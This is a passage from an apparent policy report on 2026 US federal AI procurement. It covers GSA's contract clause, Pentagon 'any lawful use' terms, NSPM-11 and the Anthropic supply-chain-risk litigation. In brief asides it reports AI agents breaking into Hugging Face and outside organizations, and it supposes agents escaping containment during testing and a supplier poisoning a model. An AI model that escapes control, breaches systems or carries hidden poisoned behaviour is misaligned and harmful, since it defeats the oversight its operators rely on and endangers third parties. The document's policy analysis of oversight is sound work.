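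But the neutrality terms became more detailed. The June draft would have prohibited contractors from introducing ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, reference documents or system prompts, according to a comparison with the final clause in Mondaq (2026). A rule about training data affects the model a developer sells to everyone, so the draft came close to imposing a condition on developers about politics when GSA had no comparable condition about weapons.

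GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software industry group, said companies providing access to someone else's model probably couldn't comply, and wanted the clause limited to model developers. It also wanted GSA to drop the restrictions on foreign open-source components. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but called some of the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights may have no contract with the company that sells the model to an agency. Nvidia argued that a supplier's duties should depend on whether it handles government data rather than whether it built the model.

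Four civil society groups, including EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), jointly objected to the neutrality requirements. Industry also opposed the terms that mattered most to the White House, but was more concerned with whether companies could comply.

### The final clause

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation on September 28, effective October 19. It planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts in a November 6 update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The table shows how five of the terms changed.

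| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to keep the system free of "ideological dogmas" | A neutral model, with no bias introduced through training or prompts | Reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and objective |
| Foreign AI | Ban on foreign components | Preference for models from US companies | Preference for US models protected from foreign government control |
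| Companies other than the main contractor | The main contractor answers for every provider | Separate clauses for four kinds of supplier | Subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents that affect the model and may affect government data |
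| Suspending use | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |

The protections for government data stayed largely the same. Sellers may not use the data to train models for other customers without permission. They must keep it separate from other customers' data and must normally delete it when the contract ends. But contractors won a clearer right to keep general improvements to their products.

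Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions a government license to use the model but doesn't describe a right to use it for every lawful purpose.

GSA also relaxed its demands on human oversight. In March it wanted each system to summarize its intermediate steps, explain why it had sent a request to one model rather than another, and link to its sources. The final clause requires sellers to provide "commercially reasonable means" for people to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that a system that reasons or acts in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it recorded, but not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The summary would still help an agency notice harmful steps, provided it included them.

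The narrower incident rule probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. GSA wrote the rule to protect the agency's data, and it does that reasonably well.

A contractor must give 30 days' notice before replacing a model. It must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its answers more biased or reduces its performance. These duties might be useful to an agency that wanted to monitor safety, because developers often change their models after the agency has chosen one.

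GSA also limited what a contractor owes for removing a system after a termination for cause to 25 percent of the affected order, which would have been 25 cents for one of the one-dollar OneGov deals.

### Who decides what counts as ideology?

Jessica Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the neutrality language. She considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but notes that the executive order limits how far GSA can retreat from it. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods connected with the "unbiased AI principles". The clause no longer lists those principles, so contractors have to look them up in the executive order.

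GSA also kept the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, finds it hard to criticize testing for bias but says she doesn't know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could call content ideological as an excuse not to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT sees a similar risk in the words "accuracy" and "objectivity", though he thinks the shorter clause gives officials less opportunity for political pressure than the drafts did.

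Even officials acting in good faith would have trouble measuring neutrality. OMB suggests prompt pairs, in which a tester makes the same request from two political perspectives. Suppose a model given 500 pairs of essay requests refuses 30 of the conservative requests but only 10 of the liberal ones. The difference may reveal bias, or the tester may have written the conservative requests more harshly. Another tester with different politics could choose pairs that gave the opposite result.

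Lawfare makes a more basic objection, that bias is inherent in the data and design of all AI systems. A model tends to repeat the views most common in its training data, whether or not they are accurate. A developer that leaves those views alone will produce a slanted model, but correcting the slant requires it to decide deliberately which views deserve more weight, which is close to what the order prohibits.

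Truth-seeking and neutrality can also conflict. A model that gives the Earth's age as about 4.5 billion years disfavors the viewpoint that the Earth is a few thousand years old. Taken literally, the Energy Department's clause requires the model to give the accurate answer without disfavoring that viewpoint.

The administration could reply that agencies don't need a perfect measure. A test can expose large differences in how a model treats the two political parties even if it can't reliably detect small ones, and OMB relies more on disclosure than on a passing score. This answers part of the measurement objection, but a contractor still wouldn't know how much bias would lose it the contract, which is a serious gap when payment depends on compliance.

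The terms may also raise a free speech problem, depending on how much of a developer's business they affect. An agency can decide what its own chatbot says. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media laws, the Supreme Court reasoned that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. If a contract dictated how a developer trained the model it sold to everyone, the developer could argue that the government was interfering in this way. It would have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as the developer's speech, which is unsettled, and that *Moody* applies when the government is a customer rather than a regulator.

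The 2013 decision on HIV funding suggests that neutrality terms are legally safest when a developer can comply through a system prompt for the agency's copy. GSA made its clause easier to defend by dropping the June draft's rule on training data. A requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities would probably cause fewer problems of this kind, even if it covered all of a developer's models.

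### How the two imaginary developers would fare

Alder, the hypothetical developer that tests carefully but keeps poor paperwork, gains little from M-26-04. Its system card would describe far more testing for dangerous capabilities than the card from Birch, which writes excellent documents but barely tests. But OMB set no minimum for what a card must contain, so a short one would be enough. If an agency requested more, it would mainly ask about bias, and Birch could run a bias test without doing any weapons-related testing.

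Alder has a better chance at the Energy Department. An officer who requested red-teaming results and scored the companies' ability to reduce risks would see the difference between them. But she could read "risk mitigation" as covering only the department's own use of the model, and then Birch might win on the quality of its documents.

GSA's March draft would have favored Birch. Alder would have had to remove any separate filter that blocked lawful government requests or persuade the agency to accept it, while Birch had few filters to remove.

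The final clause requires contractors to report changes that weaken their guardrails. Alder, whose guardrails are strict, may therefore have more to report over time than Birch, which never had many. An agency that counted the notices could easily conclude that Birch was safer. It would do better to test both models on the same fixed set of dangerous requests after each update.

### Using these terms for safety

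Officials turned a broad political aim into contract terms in less than ten months. OMB issued its memorandum 141 days after the president's order, and the Energy Department sent out its clause 148 days later. A president who wanted models tested for dangerous capabilities could therefore expect the first contract clauses in about the same time. They might come sooner, because CAISI already runs such tests, whereas agencies had no accepted test for neutrality.

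GSA's experience suggests that a safety condition would be more likely to survive if compliance were easy to check. In just under seven months of drafting, the agency dropped or softened most of its language on neutrality but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the limits on training with government data. A seller can tell whether it has met a deadline or trained on an agency's data. A promise to give CAISI access to a model before release would be similarly easy to check.

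Some safety conditions may not need a new clause. Agencies must already request a model card for every language model they buy, and OMB allows them to score its contents. The Energy Department's clause requires the contractor to document the model's known risks, and the parties agree that this duty is material. A contractor that deliberately left out an alarming test result might therefore face a False Claims Act case, at least if the result concerned a risk relevant to the department.

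GSA's power to test models could be more useful still. In both the March draft and the final clause, the agency reserved the right to run automated assessments of a model's "safety", which it did not define. Will quotes the final clause as also covering "other factors determined by the Government". GSA could use its existing agreement with CAISI to develop a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, and suspend any model that did badly. The March draft allowed GSA to test only the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so tests under those terms would not cover the version the developer released to the public.

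## What defense and intelligence agencies ask of frontier developers

Most civilian rules for buying AI exempt national security systems, so the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies write many of their own terms. Since January 2026, the department has mainly wanted frontier developers' newest models and permission to use them for any lawful purpose. The public parts of its agreements contain few requirements for how a developer tests or secures its models.

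### How frontier models entered military work

OpenAI's terms still prohibited military use in 2023, but Microsoft had a license to the same technology and offered it through its Azure cloud under different policies. The Pentagon was a Microsoft customer, and TechRadar reports that several OpenAI employees later said it had used the models through Azure. A developer's use restriction, like a safety condition, can fail because a company in the middle doesn't pass it on.

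By 2025 the developers were seeking military work. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Anthropic's models were the first to run on classified military networks. In July 2025, the Pentagon made prototype awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

The terms were not public until a news site sued for them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to provide their best language models, brief officials on how the models performed and join tabletop exercises. In return, they could receive the department's test data and briefings on its missions. Google was also to lead seminars on using AI responsibly.

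One duty in the agreements resembles a condition on the developer. Each company had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that the department could prepare for dangers from the next frontier models, including those the companies planned to sell to everyone. But the published language doesn't require a company to run particular tests, or to change its plans if the forecast is alarming. The redacted parts could contain a stricter duty.

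Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She thinks their forecasts so far rest on little evidence. The same objection applies to any seller that assesses its own product, but these companies can also report in classified briefings, where no outside expert could challenge them.

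While defending a deal of its own, OpenAI claimed that its competitors had reduced the technical safeguards on their models for earlier national security work and relied mainly on their usage policies to restrict use. If this is right, the first agreements depended on the department following the developers' written rules.

### The directive of January 9, 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided that the department should no longer accept such rules. On January 9, he issued three AI and data memoranda, including *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into every contract for AI services.

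Hegseth's reason was that the department needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This appeared under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", next to an order to avoid models with ideological "tuning". As Defense One (2026) explains, AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, rather than a higher one.

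The rest of the directive is about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it. He also wanted vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". A developer could still delay a public release to finish its safety tests, because the 30 days start only at release. But spending three extra months testing a version for classified networks could count against it. The deadline would also leave the department less time for its own tests.

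The only other primary criterion Hegseth set was a model's "objectivity", and he gave officials 90 days to develop benchmarks for it. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. Hegseth did not make safety testing by the developer a primary criterion. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, so it might remove a safety condition that an official added to a contract.

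### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic refused to extend its agreement to classified networks unless the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then signed deals with Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI signed on February 27, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the deal as "definitely rushed".

OpenAI has published more of its contract than anyone else. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or make other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person.

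The surveillance terms at first prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to permit monitoring with some constraint. On March 2, after criticism, the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new language also covers personal data that the government buys, such as phone location records. The law on such purchases is unsettled, and Anthropic had sought similar protection, according to Fortune (2026).

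Lawyers could still argue over the amendment. An analyst who collects thousands of Americans' messages while searching foreign ones might say that the surveillance of Americans wasn't intentional. The clause also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the department might read as allowing whatever the named laws allow.

Google signed two months later. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays a report that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", on networks used for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware. The contract reportedly includes qualified language that the system shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Congress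 stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calling this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Whether he is right may depend on whether the contract uses "shall not", which creates a duty, or "should not", which usually doesn't.

xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). The table compares what is public.

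| Company | Uses allowed | Who controls the safety filters | Stated limits | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | OpenAI | Domestic surveillance, some autonomous weapons, some high-stakes decisions | Excerpts chosen by OpenAI and a redacted contract |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Google, but it must change them on request | Qualified language on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Press reports |
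| xAI | Any lawful purpose | Not public | Not public | Press reports |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Any lawful purpose | Not public | Not public | Press reports |

A developer can also limit military work by turning down projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Withdrawing keeps Google's engineers off the project, but the Pentagon's new deal with Google might still let it use Gemini if a swarm's software needed a language model.

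### A model that rarely refuses

Permission to use a model for everything lawful is less useful if the model refuses some lawful requests. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to rank targets for drone strikes. The department evidently saw this problem. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that would have had OpenAI test and refine "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates".

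OpenAI says that this was the department's draft, that the company rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The department's spokesman said the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI. Some doubt remains because the news site had asked only for final documents, and the government's lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The February 27 contract also has a section on Mission Models, but the government redacted all of its text.

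The same contract has a redacted section called "System Oversight". The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. However, the government had not yet produced either company's agreements for classified networks, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI negotiated better oversight.

A lower refusal rate isn't necessarily dangerous. A medic who asks how a nerve agent affects the lungs needs an answer, and a model trained for the public may refuse. A version for vetted users makes sense if the department controls access to it. But that version would be more valuable to steal than the public one, so a contract that requires fewer refusals should also require better security.

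### Which limits remain, and who can enforce them

The law still applies under all of these contracts. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, surveillance statutes restrict the collection of their communications, and the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians. Courts and Congress can enforce these limits, but suing over secret surveillance is hard. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge because the plaintiffs could only speculate that the government would intercept their messages.

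For autonomous weapons, the main limit is the department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The weapons must also pass realistic tests, and, with some exceptions, senior officials must approve them before formal development begins (DefenseScoop, 2023).

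OpenAI's clause on weapons is narrower than it looks, because it applies where department policy "requires human control" and the directive requires human *judgment*. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), that standard has no agreed definition and doesn't require an operator to be in constant control. A commander who approves an attack on a group of tanks and then sends drones that choose among them may have exercised enough judgment. If so, current policy may not require the kind of human control that would trigger OpenAI's clause.

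OpenAI claims its contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen them. The published text only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites a dated directive, but the clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date.

OpenAI's technical safeguards may therefore matter more than its wording. The company runs its models only in the cloud, so they can't operate inside a drone, and keeps "full discretion" over its filters. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are supposed to notice misuse. The cloud restriction would stop a model from steering a drone that had lost its radio link, but not from choosing targets and sending them to drones over a network. Just Security expects autonomy to move from individual weapons into such networks.

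OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke its promises, but it would first have to find out, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this is difficult. A reporter asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, and he said he did not know. OpenAI's staff with security clearances might see more, but they couldn't lawfully tell the public about classified misuse. Nobody outside the contract can enforce it, and The Intercept (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, denied any obligation to share the contract's language.

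The Pentagon's enforcement of its responsible AI tenets, six principles from a 2021 memo, looks weak. GAO investigators asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the tenets, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the results. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing problem is clearer, since the office that teaches the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the jobs by February 2026.

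### The security memorandum of June 5

President Trump extended the department's approach to the intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, and with it the plan to write measures of AI safety into the purchasing rules. The new policy has four "pillars":

- **Adoption** means getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay".
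- **Adaptation** means using commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customizing it where necessary.
- **Assurance** means that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.
- **Accountability** means that agencies must not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads answer for its use.

The assurance pillar contains the memorandum's main demand on vendors. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that national security staff depend on. Companies also may not "materially modify" such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

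This rule seems to conflict with OpenAI's contract. OpenAI wants to update its filters as it sees fit, and a stricter filter could prevent a use that the department wants. Perhaps the two sides would treat routine updates as too small for the rule to cover, or the government could approve updates in advance. But a seller that needs permission to tighten a safeguard no longer has full discretion over it. The rule could also delay an urgent repair, such as one to stop spies from taking over a developer's agents.

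Under the policy, agencies must end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The order also covers subcontractors, as Tillipman points out, so a developer couldn't keep an agency's business by selling through an integrator. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for work that national security requires, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

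As written, this is the strongest incentive in any of the government's AI purchasing policies. It covers indirect sales, applies regardless of contract size, and can be used without proving fault. But the memorandum doesn't define a "pattern" or give the company a hearing. The most obvious target is a developer that keeps restrictions on how its models are used.

An official could also try to use the termination power on safety grounds. The memorandum calls for AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. A developer whose agents repeatedly escaped during testing would have trouble showing that it could do either. But the four pillars describe what AI agencies should adopt, and don't mention how a company handles models it hasn't sold them. There appears to be no public case of an agency using the power for any purpose.

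Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the memorandum's surveillance ban and termination power as signs of caution, while *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. EPIC is more convincing on surveillance, because the memorandum bans only surveillance that was already unlawful, and Small Wars Journal notes that the ban has no dedicated oversight mechanism.

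The memorandum does more for security, telling the Defense Department, the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft. The government could share intelligence about threats, help vet employees and run joint red-team exercises. A developer that accepted this help would better protect the model it sells to all its customers. The offer benefits developers that cooperate on security, but a company can decline it and keep its contracts.

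### What followed the memorandum

Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell on September 3 or October 3, and some of the resulting documents will be classified. Hegseth had to update Directive 3000.09 by September 3, but no new version appears to be public. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the argument over what the update should contain. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the four pillars to become contract requirements.

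The department has published other AI rules since June, mostly to carry out different policies. Its October guidance on "unbiased AI" gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice that a model's output may have broken the neutrality principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Buyers may also ask how the developer evaluated a model and what safeguards the model has. As with the civilian version, an interested officer could use those questions to learn about safety.

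A September instruction on software sets sensible product conditions for AI coding tools. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, vendors must guarantee not to train outside models on the department's data, and must let officials audit and monitor how staff use the tools.

### What the intelligence agencies buy

Very little is public about the intelligence agencies' purchases, partly because OMB's inventory and purchasing rules exempt them. NSPM-11 required them to revise their buying procedures by October 3 so they could quickly adopt new models from several vendors, but it didn't require them to disclose which models they choose.

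The best-documented arrangement excludes three intelligence agencies from OpenAI's February agreement. Mulligan said the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency couldn't use the company's services under it without a separate contract modification. OpenAI's published excerpts don't include such a clause, and the company reports only that the department "affirmed" the exclusion. Mulligan has also said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards.

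A contract that excludes intelligence agencies may still allow intelligence work. Mulligan reportedly told a colleague that the contract doesn't cover activities under Title 50, the part of federal law that governs most of what the CIA and NSA do. Military units operate mainly under Title 10, but Fortune (2026) reports that legal scholars doubt the line between the two is clear. For example, a military analyst and an NSA analyst may study the same intercepted messages.

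The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive, which covers its intelligence offices, offers a rare look at the rules an agency sets for itself. A revised version lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses", as long as the exception is consistent with law and governmentwide policy (MeriTalk, *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). The department still prohibits arrests or searches based solely on an AI's output, but an official can now apparently waive this prohibition with written reasons, if no other rule prevents it.

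### Permission, reliability and safety practices

A seller's use restrictions, a model's reliability and a developer's safety practices are separate subjects, though debates over military AI often treat them as one. Suppose the Air Force wants a model to study drone video and mark vehicles to attack. The seller's use restrictions determine whether the Air Force may use the model this way. The model's reliability depends on how often it mistakes, for example, a school bus for a troop carrier. The developer's safety practices include protecting the model's weights from theft and testing its models for weapons knowledge before public release.

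A company can hold firm on how its models are used and still fail to contain its agents. Anthropic held to its use restrictions in 2026 at great expense, yet its models breached three outside organizations. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and its agents broke into Hugging Face. A buyer could not have judged from their positions on military use which company was better at containing its agents.

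Safety practices and use restrictions overlap. A company may restrict autonomous weapons because it doesn't think its model is reliable enough to choose targets, and that restriction could end once the model improves. An objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as the model improves, because a more accurate model makes surveillance more effective. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons is a safety practice when it protects the public, but a military laboratory may see it as a use restriction.

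An "any lawful use" term covers only what the department may do with a model. The department could demand that term and also require strong evidence of reliability, independent audits and good security. So far it has insisted on the term, promised to test for reliability and left most safety practices to the developers, apart from the security framework that Congress ordered for defense contractors. A developer that wants the department's business therefore gains more from relaxing its usage policy than from improving its safety testing.

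### Should a supplier be able to say no?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war or outlaw a weapon, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued that a private company shouldn't hold "the rules and the policies of the United States military". A company usually lacks the classified information needed to judge an operation, and it can change its rules when it gets a new owner or its employees revolt. If three suppliers had different policies, soldiers would have to remember which lawful orders each model would help with.

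The argument against vendor control is strongest during a war. Suppose a base relies on a model to detect incoming missiles, and the vendor decides that the conflict violates its policy. If the vendor can switch the model off, its executives may decide whether soldiers live. Even a vendor that never used this power could influence decisions by having it. Toh and Mullins, who are critical of the Pentagon, trace its dependence on AI companies to decades of privatization. Khlaaf worries about companies making wartime decisions that are a state's responsibility. People who want stricter limits on military AI can therefore also object to letting companies set them.

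The best case for limits set by vendors is that the executive branch usually interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and the people affected can rarely sue. A defense secretary can rewrite the policy on autonomous weapons without a vote. Congress moves slowly and had not passed rules on these uses when Google signed its deal. In the meantime, a company's refusal to help track Americans through purchased data may be one of the few checks that operate before the harm occurs.

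Vendors also know things that the buyer doesn't. A developer that has watched its model fail in testing has good reason to say that the model shouldn't choose targets, just as a manufacturer can set a maximum load for a crane. If a vendor refuses to sell, the government can still pursue its policy as long as it can buy from someone else or build its own system. The department quickly signed deals with Anthropic's competitors, though Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

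Both arguments are weaker when the government can buy from other suppliers. If one developer refuses and a competitor's model is good enough, the refusal does little harm to democratic control, but it also protects few people. If every leading developer refused together, their limits would constrain the government, and the objection to unelected executives making military policy would be strongest. Vendor limits are therefore a poor substitute for law, although they can draw attention to a gap in it.

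Much of the democratic argument also concerns a vendor's power to interfere after the sale, rather than limits both sides accepted beforehand. The department could prohibit remote shutdowns, require long notice before a vendor leaves and still sign a contract that excludes certain uses. It would know what it was buying, and could look for another supplier if it needed those uses. NSPM-11's ban on disabling a system addresses the danger in the missile example. Hegseth's "any lawful use" term goes further, because it also rules out limits the department could have planned around.

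Congress could settle some of this. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defense secretary could then no longer drop that standard by revising a directive, and vendors would not have to defend it in contract negotiations. Lawmakers would still have to decide what level is appropriate, which the department has left vague.

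## The exclusion of Anthropic from defense contracts

In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws meant to protect government systems from tampering. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. No other frontier developer is known to have been penalized as harshly through federal purchasing, and the penalty was not a response to how Anthropic tests, secures or releases its models.

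### Two limits and a deadline

Anthropic's limits on how Claude could be used caused little trouble at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. By January 2026, the usage policy for defense work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the policy by technical means.

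The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a term that Hegseth made standard policy in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, from December 4 to March 4.

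Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

Michael later said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He took this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. Anthropic may have meant it as a concession, since the alternative was a limit with no exceptions, but an officer would understandably not want to have to call a software company during an attack.

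On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. He was thus threatening both to exclude Claude as too dangerous to use and to compel Anthropic to supply it because it was too important to do without. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

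### Three orders in five days

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

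In the *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, gave examples of how broadly these posts applied. The president's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and Hegseth's would have disqualified a defense contractor for using Claude in a customer service chatbot.

Agencies began to comply within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform the same day, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

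Michael's four-page risk memo, the formal justification, is dated March 2, one business day after the posts. Hegseth made the designations official on March 3. They covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

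### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth used two statutes. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the department's classified networks. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
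| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | "Covered articles", mainly information technology, and the data on them |
| Who can exclude a supplier | The Defense Department | Any executive agency |
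| Main steps | Consult officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and explain the alternatives to Congress | Notify the supplier in advance and find that nothing less intrusive would work |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | The appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

Neither law allowed Hegseth's wider boycott. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no statutory authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, though the department never withdrew the order.

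Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because the two laws send challenges to different courts. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, the boycott and the section 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge (*Order*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

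On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

### Does a risk need bad intent?

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto", and that this was enough to make the company a supply chain risk under section 3252. Lin disagreed because she read "adversary", "sabotage" and "maliciously" as referring to covert attacks, not to a supplier that openly states its terms and withdraws if the customer won't accept them.

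Lin also found that the department had misunderstood the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model after delivering it. A delivered model does not change, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the department had no specific reason to suspect this one.

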